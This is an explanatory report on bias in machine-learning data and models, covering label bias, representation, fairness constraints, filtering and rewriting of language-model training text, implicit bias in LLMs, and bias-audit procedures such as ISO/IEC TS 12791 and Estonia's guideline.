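None of these models was given the protected attribute, so biased labels could lead them to penalise a group only through proxies. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the proxies predicted the protected attribute using AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.93 for gender in the Adult data, above 0.98 for marital status, the crime data and the chest X-rays, and below 0.7 for COMPAS and Folktables.

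When the proxies were strong, flipped labels mostly harmed the disadvantaged group. When they were weak, the model could not distinguish the groups well enough and gave fewer favourable predictions to both. This explains why, on COMPAS, flipping every favourable label left a slightly smaller gap than flipping none. Flipping them all cut the true positive rate from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for black defendants. A support vector classifier ended up giving nobody in either group a favourable prediction. Its gap was therefore zero, and a developer who checked only equal opportunity would have thought it perfectly fair.

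Removing proxies helps most when they are strong. Dropping the feature most closely correlated with marital status greatly reduced unfairness in the Adult data, while dropping the equivalent feature for ethnicity made almost no difference in Folktables. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "Data Bias Profile", which would report the strength of proxies, the balance between groups and signs of label bias, to help developers choose a correction. They set no thresholds, and concede that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

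### Can adding people do harm?

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two kinds of bias. With 20% of favourable labels flipped, the gap was larger in six of the eight comparisons when the training data included the disadvantaged group than when it left the group out. A model trained without the group's biased labels bases its predictions for members of the group on data from everyone else, which may make those predictions more favourable.

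The evidence for this is weaker than the count suggests, because in five of the six comparisons the difference was smaller than its standard deviation over the ten repetitions. The exception was marital status in the Adult data, where leaving out unmarried and divorced people had reduced the gap even without flipped labels. The results are good evidence that adding people with biased labels may not help, but weak evidence for leaving a group out. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their findings as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

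The experiments' "unbiased" test sets were random samples of the original data, so they kept whatever bias it already had. In the COMPAS data, for instance, both the training and test labels come from arrests. The results therefore show the effects of adding bias to these data sets, but not how biased the data sets were to begin with.

The researchers also removed people at random, so those who remained were typical of their group. After they removed 80% of the women, the Adult training data still contained more than 2,000, enough for a simple model to learn from. Real data sets often lack particular kinds of people. For example, an employer that recruits mainly at universities may have plenty of women in its records but hardly any who left school at 16.

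### When representation does matter

Face analysis is the best-known case in which scarce data seems to have caused harm. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

*Gender Shades* found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one standard collection of face images and 86.2% of another. A company that tested its product on these collections could report a low error rate even if the product often failed for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru found the problem by assembling a new collection balanced by gender and skin type.

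Their audit tested the companies' finished products and not their training data, so it doesn't prove that a shortage of training images caused the errors, though that is still the most natural explanation. Label bias is an unlikely cause, because nobody had an obvious reason to record darker-skinned women as men.

These results are compatible with those of Ceccon and colleagues. A group's absence from training data matters little if the same features predict the outcome in every group. If a degree and five years' experience indicate a good accountant of either sex, a model can learn this mostly from men. Absence matters much more if the model has to learn different information for each group, as a face classifier may when lighting and skin tone change how features look in a photograph. Ceccon and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind in images of skin conditions. Removing people with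 the darkest skin from the training data hardly changed the equal opportunity gap, but the model's balanced accuracy for them, which had been slightly better than for people with lighter skin, became three or four points worse.

### When the remedy is a different label

Sometimes the records are accurate and representative, but the label measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualify for additional appointments and help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year.

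The researchers compared scores with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. At the score where patients automatically qualified, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

The cause was the label, because the developers wanted to predict who would need care but trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Because access to care is unequal, Americans spend less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. At this hospital, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits.

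Collecting more records from Black patients would not have solved this, because those records would have shown the same low spending. Checking the labels for mistakes would not have helped either, because the costs were correct. The program predicted them well enough to look effective by some measures of accuracy.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to *Research Insights*, a summary from the American health policy foundation NIHCM, they simulated this by replacing patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. They then tested models that predicted other outcomes, and judged each by how much it reduced the gap in illness between Black patients and other patients with the same score.

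The hospital could change the label because it had better evidence of need, including diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. Diagnoses can be biased too, since someone who seldom sees a doctor is less likely to receive one, but test results give a partial check. An employer with only its hiring records has no comparable evidence. It could use performance reviews, if it has them, instead of hiring decisions, but they cover only the people it hired and may reflect the prejudices of the managers who wrote them.

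### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Most corrections reduce accuracy if the developer measures it against the original labels. Kamiran and Calders worked out the smallest possible loss for a model that starts out copying the labels perfectly and must keep the number of favourable decisions the same:

accuracy lost = 2 × men's share × women's share × reduction in the gap

Closing the whole gap in the hiring example would lower the model's accuracy by 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 12 percentage points. This loss corresponds to the 120 applicants whose outcomes have to change.

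Real models' predictions are already uncertain for many people, so changing some borderline decisions reduces accuracy less. When Kamiran and Calders resampled US census data by duplicating and dropping borderline cases, a decision tree's gap fell from 16.5 points to 3.3, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time, so this modest drop in accuracy is nearly a fifth of the tree's improvement over that baseline.

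Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that high accuracy is a debatable goal when the labels come from a biased process. A model whose predictions match those labels less often may be more accurate about the people they describe.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can sometimes recover the best possible model from biased data. Suppose, in a variation on the hiring example, that the employer had 300 qualified men and 200 qualified women, hired all of the men, and rejected 120 of the women at random. Most women who look qualified are now labelled "rejected", so a model that aims only to match the records will reject all 200, contradicting the records for the 80 who were hired.

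If equal opportunity is required on the same records, a model that accepts all the qualified men must also accept all 80 of the women the employer hired. It can't distinguish them from the 120 qualified women the employer rejected, so it must accept those too. Its accuracy falls from 92% to 88% measured against the records, but rises from 80% to 100% measured against actual qualifications.

Demographic parity would give the same result here, but it fails if qualified women are also missing from the records. If half of them were missing, the records would contain 300 women, of whom 100 are qualified. The correct model would then accept 50% of the men and 33% of the women, which violates demographic parity. It would still satisfy equal opportunity, because it accepts every qualified man and woman.

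The theorem holds only if the bias and the random error in the labels are small enough. Otherwise, the constraint may lead to a model that rejects everyone or accepts everyone. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to many more kinds of data and model, as long as the best model is fair and its advantage is robust.

The result in the hiring example depends heavily on the assumption that the rejections were random. Suppose instead that the 120 rejected women were exactly those with career breaks. A model could copy the employer by rejecting women with career breaks and accepting the other 80. It would match the records perfectly and satisfy equal opportunity as measured on them, but it would turn away 120 qualified women. The employer's records can't show whether the rejections were random or followed a pattern like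 this.

Real data that contains both biased and better labels is rare. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses one such data set, which covers 856 school pupils and includes both people's guesses about how each pupil would do and the actual results. As models trained on the guesses became fairer, they became less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The methods that lost the least accuracy against the guesses also tended to do worse against the actual results, so a developer who picked a method by its score on biased labels could choose badly.

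This supports the theory, but it comes from one small data set, and the school results may be biased themselves. It also doesn't show that fairness involves no trade-off when the labels are accurate.

Defrance and colleagues also compared ten methods on much larger sets of US census data. Methods that correct only the training data struggled to meet strict limits on unfairness. In a task about public health insurance, one of these methods, which converts the data into a fair representation, met some of the limits, but the resulting model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.81 for an uncorrected model. A penalty applied during training met the same limits with no measurable loss, at least when the researchers judged the models' scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. A developer who may change only the data therefore can't use some of the most effective methods.

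### What this means for rules about representative data

Representation is attractive to regulate because an inspector can check it by counting. Japan's guidelines and the EU's AI Act both call for representative data. But a developer can meet that requirement and make a model worse. Suppose the employer buys the records of 200 more women from a company that hired only 15% of its female applicants. Men and women will be equally represented, but the share of women labeled "hired" will fall from 25% to 22%.

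Rules should therefore give at least as much attention to labels as to how well each group is represented. For the health program, the most useful question was whether cost was a good measure of need, and counting Black and White patients would not have led anyone to ask it. Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers to state what their data is supposed to measure. Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers also compare several possible labels before choosing one.

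Representation of disadvantaged groups is most valuable in test data. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that when good records from such a group are scarce, developers should give testing priority over training. If the employer's test data contains only 20 qualified women and the model accepts half of them, the true positive rate for women in general could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The test could therefore miss a serious problem or show one that doesn't exist. In the German credit data, the gap between age groups averaged 0.07 but had a standard deviation of 0.13 across the ten repetitions. With so few people to test on, a developer who corrected the training data might be unable to tell whether it had helped.

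## Can bias be filtered out of the text that trains language models?

A developer can correct a table of hiring records because it has a column for the outcome and usually one for sex, but the text that trains a large language model has no such columns. Most of it comes from web pages, and the model learns by predicting the next word or piece of a word. At that stage nobody knows whether the finished model will screen job applicants, write stories or answer medical questions. A language model has far more than two later uses, and Lechner and colleagues' theorems ruled out a general guarantee of fairness even for data with two.

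Nobody can read all the text either. C4, a data set that Google researchers made from an April 2019 snapshot of the web, contains 365 million documents. A full-time reader who spent a minute on each would need about 3,000 years to finish, and newer data sets contain trillions of words.

### Stereotypes in ordinary sentences

Suppose 100 sentences in the training text begin "The engineer said that", and 80 of them continue with "he" and 20 with "she". The model's error is smallest when it gives "he" a probability of 0.8, just as the hiring model did best by copying the employer's hiring rates. None of the 100 sentences is offensive, and many may be accurate, so a filter that checks sentences one at a time will keep them all. China's limits on discriminatory training data miss this kind of bias for the same reason.

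*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that C4, a corpus of web text, had more positive language around some ethnic groups than others. In paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned "Arab". A question-answering model built on C4 also tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs when it was given questions without the information needed to answer them, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The paper doesn't claim to prove that the text caused the model's bias.

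More recent work supports the link. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured how much more often than chance a group's name and a stereotyped word occur together in the training text. The stronger this association was, the stronger the model's preference for the stereotype tended to be. The correlation was absent at the start of training and appeared within the first 2,000 steps.

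### How filters choose what to delete

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight kinds of filter, most of which rely on one of three methods. A word list filter deletes any page or sentence that contains a listed word. A classifier is a small model, trained on examples labelled by people, that scores each passage for toxicity (abusive, obscene or threatening language) or for its resemblance to text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia. The developer then deletes passages that score too high for toxicity or too low for resemblance. Source selection blocks certain websites or collects text only from chosen ones. For example, the OpenWebText data set contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times.

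Outsiders often can't tell which of these a developer chose. In the survey, the reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filter for harmful text, and other reports covered filtering in only a sentence or two.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on web pages that named people whose gender and origin they could look up. The word list behind C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. By their figures, this lowered women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. A classifier that kept pages resembling OpenWebText had a much larger effect in the other direction. It removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women, which would raise women's share to about 25%. Only the word lists and toxicity classifiers affected women most, although Stranisci and Hardmeier draw that conclusion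 about filters in general. Most of the shortage of women was already present in the unfiltered web pages.

### What a word list removed from C4

C4's makers dropped every page that contained any word from a list originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting "bad" words. The list included slurs, but also the word "sex". This filter removed about 30 million documents, or 8% of those that had passed the other filters.

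When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was most likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

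They then estimated the dialect of each document with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The word list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The list did not account for words that are insults in one community but ordinary or friendly in another.

The word list was not the main reason that C4 contains so little African American English. The dialect made up 0.07% of the finished data set and, by the same figures, would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. People may write less in dialect on web pages than on Twitter, or a model trained on tweets may fail to recognise the dialect on web pages.

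Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering with word lists, partly because the lists miss a lot of biased text. The sentence "Women don't belong in engineering" would pass because it contains no obscene word.

Newer filters have similar problems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four filters, including C4's word list, on sentences from the web that at least one of the filters had flagged. A toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Because the comparison left out sentences that no filter had flagged, these percentages don't show how often ordinary text about either group gets deleted.

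Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so people would probably agree with the filters more often on typical text. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a filter has judged a text correctly.

### Detoxification and minority dialects

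Developers can also try to make a model less toxic after training it on web text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One trained the model further on harmless text. Two steered its choice of words as it generated text, and the last generated ten continuations and picked the least toxic.

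They measured the side effects with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. A good detoxification method should raise perplexity on toxic text and leave it unchanged on other text.

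The methods made toxic text less likely, but they also made the model worse at predicting harmless text, and to an uneven degree. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before any correction, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the most extreme setting of another method, that ratio was almost 400. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets found that the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic if the tweet was in African American English.

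Xu and colleagues trace this to label bias. All four methods learned to recognise toxic text from comments that people had labelled. Labellers who didn't know African American English often mistook it for abuse, and comments that mentioned minorities were often attacks on those groups. The methods therefore learned to avoid the dialect and the names of the groups along with the abuse. A classifier that filters training text can learn the same mistake from such labels.

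### Rewriting the text

If a text has 80 sentences that call an engineer "he" and 20 that say "she", a developer would have to delete 60 harmless sentences to balance them. Counterfactual data augmentation instead uses a program to swap words such as "he", "mother" or "king" for their counterparts. If the program adds a swapped copy of every sentence, the text will contain 100 engineers of each sex. It can also swap the words in a random half of the sentences, which makes the numbers about equal without adding sentences.

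Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, combined this with a filter for stereotypes, partly to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. They measured imbalance with a score:

*DR* = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of mentions − 1/number of groups|

In a sample of news, Wikipedia and other web text, the score for gender was 0.216, meaning 71.6% of the gendered words were male. The score uses equal shares as the target, but Görge and colleagues accept that another target, such as each group's share of the population, may suit some uses better.

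Simple swapping produces bad grammar and false history. For example, changing "kings" to "queens" in a sentence about the kings of France would describe queens who never reigned. Görge and colleagues therefore skip sentences with political or historical content and have a language model check the rest.

The method made the text more balanced, but models of up to 8 billion parameters that received further training on it did not consistently do better on tests of bias. This isn't surprising, because they had already learned from a vast amount of uncorrected text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment, in which researchers trained very small models from scratch on text that included a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence, which made the text 59% longer. Bias stopped growing during training, and the models' language skills ended up close to normal. Adding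 the same number of random duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the improvement came mostly from the balance rather than the extra text. Nobody knows whether this would work as well for a model trained on trillions of words.

Developers can also reword abusive text, which preserves information that deletion would lose. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find toxic passages and reword them while keeping their meaning, and they report less toxic output from models trained on the result. But if a passage says that women can't write software, a polite version that keeps the meaning will teach the same stereotype.

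### Bias that survives its removal

Swapping can also leave in place associations that the word lists don't cover. Görge and colleagues exclude personal names from their lists, for example, so a text that mentions more nurses called Sarah than nurses called John will still do so after swapping.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, demonstrated a similar problem with word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers had found that one set of embeddings completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". A popular remedy was to find the direction in which "he" differs from "she" and remove it from every word that should be neutral. If *g* is that direction, with length 1, a word *w* becomes

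*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*)*g*

and "nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he". But the similarity between two neutral words *w* and *v* hardly changes, because

*w*′ · *v*′ = *w* · *v* − (*w* · *g*)(*v* · *g*)

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6, and each has a gender component of 0.2. Removing the components lowers their similarity only to 0.56. The two words stay close to each other and to other jobs that people associate with women.

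Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and had a program sort them into two clusters without labels. After the correction, the clusters still matched the original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before it. For a second method, which tried to isolate gender while the embeddings were being trained, the accuracy was 85.6%. The corrections had removed the bias that the standard measure detects but left most of the gender information in the embeddings, so a résumé classifier could still learn to prefer words from the male cluster.

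### Does filtering or later correction do more?

Modern language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and then go through post-training, in which developers adjust their behaviour with example answers, ratings and other feedback. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested how these two main stages interact. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 and different amounts of added text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They then applied several corrections, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for prompts about minorities and other groups.

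| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Further training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after every correction. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model forming a more distinct internal representation of abuse when it has more examples, which makes the abuse easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. Weak steering, which shifts the model's internal activity slightly away from toxicity as it writes, hardly affected its ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering nearly doubled its perplexity.

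Later correction reduced abusive language more than filtering did. Leaving out the 4chan text lowered the toxicity score by 8 points. In the model trained on that text, preference training lowered the score by 22 points and weak steering by 33. The benefit of including toxic text shrank when its share rose much above 10%, and the best share for a larger model could be quite different. The classifier that scored the output may also have the faults that Xu and colleagues described.

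Stereotypes seem much harder to change at either stage. Yahia and colleagues examined more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training, using pairs of sentences such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotype in 50% of pairs. In one model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, as it learned basic language skills, and stayed fairly level through post-training.

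The researchers tested what post-training had changed inside the models. They scrambled the word that named the group, which weakened the preference, then restored the model's internal activity at one point and measured how much of the preference returned. Activity copied from a model before post-training worked almost as well in the post-trained version as that version's own activity, and so did copying in the other direction, so post-training had left the associations largely in place.

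Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to act during pretraining. Their evidence shows that ordinary post-training doesn't remove these associations, but it doesn't show that filtering would. They compared 25 mixtures of pretraining data, and most produced similar patterns of bias. Removing Reddit made the gender scores more balanced on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by quality raised one bias score by 3.7 points with one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 with another. None of the mixtures was designed to remove stereotypes, so one designed for that purpose might do better. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

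*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from arbitrary preferences, such as a model always choosing the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. Preferences that persisted when the question was reworded were more likely to come from pretraining. Further training reduced these by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 points for preferences that depended on the wording.

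### What remains in current models

Post-training is much better at changing models' answers to questions openly about bias than at removing bias from their other responses. In an example from *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a model asked whether men are better leaders may reject the premise and warn against gender bias. Its stories and decisions can still be biased.

Bai and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adapting the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. People typically respond faster when "black" shares a key with unpleasant words than when it shares one with pleasant words, according to *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study. For language models, the researchers replaced the timing with a written task, in which the model assigns one of two names,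 such as John or Sara, to each word in a list, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". *Could you be wrong* (2025) recounts that most current models that passed explicit tests of bias still produced racist, sexist and other stereotyped pairings.

It is uncertain how much this matters in practice. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes a long dispute over what the human test measures. One view is that it reflects patterns in a person's surroundings more than personal prejudice. A model that pairs "kitchen" with Sara has learned a pattern in English text, but it might still judge Sara's job application fairly.

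Other evidence comes closer to real use. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models showed little open prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial bias when the prompt was in African American English. The effect was particularly strong in models trained with human feedback. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that models from every provider tested produced harmful stereotypes in open-ended writing, and that the stereotypes differed by language. The Singapore résumé experiment described earlier is even more worrying for employers, because the models were judging applicants and the résumés contained no names. A developer who tested only with direct questions about race or sex could miss all of these biases.

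### When equal treatment is the mistake

Most of these tests assume that a fair model treats groups identically. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is sometimes wrong. The military draft in the United States applies to men but not women, so a model that tells both that they can be drafted, or that they can't, misinforms one group. Calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist, and a model that moderates comments should be able to take that into account.

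Wang and colleagues separate tests of facts, such as who is subject to the US military draft, from tests of values, such as how harmful an insult is to a particular group, and from tests that only measure associations. A developer can look up the correct answer about the draft, but people may reasonably disagree about the insult. The researchers put 16,000 questions covering eight situations to ten language models. They found that the ability to recognise relevant differences between groups is separate from other kinds of fairness, and that existing methods of reducing bias may weaken this ability.

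Swapping gendered words can make training text more balanced but less accurate. For example, a program might turn "men must register for the draft" into "women must register for the draft" and add the false sentence to the training text.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes part of the diagnosis, suggesting that models often know about the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier than working out what the differences imply. Its remedy is to have the model identify which differences matter in the situation before deciding. On four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for a decision in one step. If the explanation is right, better instructions could fix many of these errors without new training data.

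The two-step method still depends on a judgment about which differences matter. A model that screens job applicants should probably disregard an employment gap caused by maternity leave, which requires taking into account something that mostly affects women. It shouldn't use a candidate's sex to guess whether she will take such leave in future. Both cases involve a real difference between men and women, and no filter on the training text could teach a model to distinguish between them.

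### Should a model see biased text at all?

The best argument for filtering is that later corrections can be undone. Li and colleagues cite research showing that post-training tends to bypass a model's ability to produce abuse without erasing it, and that further training can weaken the protection, even unintentionally. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and alter. Material left out of the training data should be harder to bring back.

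Filtering works for some kinds of knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological weapons left models without the unwanted knowledge and made them resistant to tampering. It also found that filtering has not given the same lasting protection against toxicity. This is probably because technical knowledge is rare and hard to reconstruct, while an insult or a stereotype needs only common words and associations that appear throughout the rest of the text.

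The argument for keeping biased text is that a model needs examples of prejudice to recognise it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, models became steadily better at detecting toxic statements as the share of 4chan text in their training data increased. A model needs this ability to moderate a forum or check job advertisements for discriminatory wording. Filters also remove medical information, reports of discrimination and the everyday language of minorities, and a model that has seldom read a dialect will serve its speakers badly. But if biased text is kept, people who use the model before anyone has corrected it will see more abuse.

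A compromise is to keep doubtful text but label it. Li and colleagues tried two versions, in which each passage of the training text carries a note on its toxicity and the user asks for non-toxic writing. On prompts about minorities, the toxicity score fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with one version and 19.0 with the other. On a second set of prompts, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, respectively. The notes come from a classifier, so they can be wrong about dialect too, but a wrong note does less damage than a deletion because the text stays in the training data.

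On present evidence, developers have good reason to filter out spam, private data and most outright abuse, as long as they check which groups' writing the filters also remove. Filtering is a poor tool against stereotypes, because a filter that caught them all would have to delete much of what people have written about men and women at work. Balanced rewriting is more promising, but so far it has worked only in very small models.

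## How can a developer show that the requirement has been met?

A developer can offer two kinds of evidence that it has dealt with bias, which *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) calls controls and tests. Controls are documents and procedures, such as a record of who labelled the data. Tests measure what a system does, such as how often a hiring model accepts women. An outsider needs both, because an employer could have excellent records for a model that turns away qualified women, and good test results may be luck.

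Two published procedures combine them. One is technical specification TS 12791 (ISO/IEC, 2024), which covers systems that classify cases or predict a number, but not the free-form answers of a chatbot. Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs issued the other in October 2025. It consists of a guideline by Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, *Algorithmic bias risk management guideline* (2025), step-by-step instructions by the same team, *Algorithmic bias risk management* (2025), and a spreadsheet to fill in.

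| Step | ISO/IEC | Estonia | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the affected groups | Identify everyone whom bias could foreseeably affect, including groups the data doesn't label | Define the ages, sexes and languages the system must work for | How finely to divide people |
| Choose a criterion and a threshold | Set limits on error and justify them | Choose a definition of fairness and a level of harm that needs action | Both |
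| Obtain group data | Use representative test data and record its source | Record what is known about the data | How close to representative is enough |
| Test | Examine the data, then run the model | Score possible harms, and test the system if feasible | Which tests to run |
| Correct | Treat the risks found | Change the data, the model or the way staff use it | When to stop |
| Document the reasons | Explain differences in accuracy between groups | Record the scores, the decision and who made it | How much detail to give |
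| Monitor | Keep checking the system in use | Track results and collect feedback | How often |

### ISO/IEC's limits on error

Under TS 12791, an organisation must set its tolerances before it evaluates a system, and must express any limits on the system's outputs as numbers. If accuracy differs between groups, it must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. It must also name the stakeholders who took part in the decision, and those stakeholders must state whether they are satisfied, though they have no veto.

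The organisation chooses the tolerance. ISO/IEC give a maximum false negative rate as an example. If the employer set the maximum at 30%, a model that rejected 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women would pass. The employer would have to disclose the difference but would not have to remove it.

These tolerances also concern "functional correctness", or how far the system gives correct results. If the employer measures correctness against its old decisions, the test won't reveal label bias. ISO/IEC partly guard against this by asking organisations to consider, where appropriate, the effects of labels, such as "hired", that stand in for something nobody can observe.

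The specification is most useful to an employer that buys its software or data. A data supplier must provide information on the data's origin, quality checks and labelling, subject to legal limits. If it withholds any of this information, it must disclose how much and justify doing so.

### Estonia's scores

Estonia's procedure begins with a description of the system and each of its uses. A working group then lists ways bias could cause harm, ideally 10 to 30. For the hiring software, one might be "the model marks down career breaks, so qualified mothers lose interviews". Members score the likelihood and impact of each harm, preferably in private so that the first opinion doesn't sway the rest, and then agree on a final score.

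The group chooses countermeasures for every harm that scores above the organisation's threshold, and scores each of these harms again as if those measures were in place. Someone with authority to accept risks for the organisation then decides whether to use the system.

The second score is therefore a forecast. A team could plan to add a fairness penalty, assume it will work, lower the score and release the model. Bogdanov and colleagues recommend a bias test when nobody has tested the system and a test seems viable. But they make information on training data optional because it may be unavailable, so a team could fill in the whole spreadsheet without measuring anything.

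The organisation also sets the thresholds. The guideline's examples of harm range from one death during a system's lifetime to 0.5% of the population losing their jobs every year, or about 7,000 people in Estonia. Bogdanov and colleagues list five definitions of fairness for loans, warn that they contradict each other, and leave the choice to the organisation.

Three Estonian public bodies tried the procedure. *Report of the Testing the Public ADM Systems in Estonia* (2025), by the Gender Equality and Equal Treatment Commissioner's Office of Estonia, found that the procedure took 17 to 18 hours for a system that helps assess grant applications, and about half a working day for a first assessment of a chatbot. Participants said the procedure brought up risks they had not explicitly considered. One project manager did most of the assessment of the grants system because technical experts and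 users were unavailable.

The chatbot team struggled with the scoring because they considered no level of misinformation acceptable. The instructions now include a reply to organisations that refuse to accept any remaining risk: "Everything that people do is open to risks." The trial, which was based on three interviews of about an hour each, shows that the procedure takes little time. It didn't measure whether any system became fairer.

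### What a group of 50 can show

Suppose a hiring model selects 20 of 50 disabled applicants, or 40%. That figure is exact for those 50 people, but the developer wants to know how the model treats disabled applicants in general. If *p* is the selection rate and *n* the number of people, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/50) = 0.136

The range is therefore 26% to 54%. Ranges calculated this way include the true rate about 95% of the time. If the model selects half of the other applicants, it may be selecting disabled people at anywhere from little more than half that rate to slightly above it.

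Collecting more data reduces the margin of error slowly. Halving it takes 200 people, and reducing it to five percentage points takes about 370. Equal opportunity is even harder to test, because the test uses only the qualified members of each group.

Small samples also make it hard to detect changes through monitoring. Suppose 50 disabled people apply each month and the model's selection rate for them drops from 40% to 30%. The employer would need data on about 180 of these applicants, or nearly four months of data, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

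A developer also needs fresh data to test corrections. Someone who tries 20 versions of a model on the same 50 people and keeps the fairest will probably pick one whose result was partly luck.

### Overlapping groups

Combining characteristics shrinks the samples quickly. The employer's 1,000 applicants include 400 women. If one applicant in ten belongs to an ethnic minority and one in five is over 55, and these characteristics are unrelated, then 40 of the women belong to a minority and eight of those are over 55. If the model selects three of the eight, a method suited to small samples gives a range of about 9% to 76% for the group's selection rate.

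Dividing 1,000 people by two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and whether they have a disability makes 80 groups, with an average of 12.5 people in each. If the developer tests every group at the usual 5% significance level, the tests will wrongly flag about four groups even if the model is perfectly fair.

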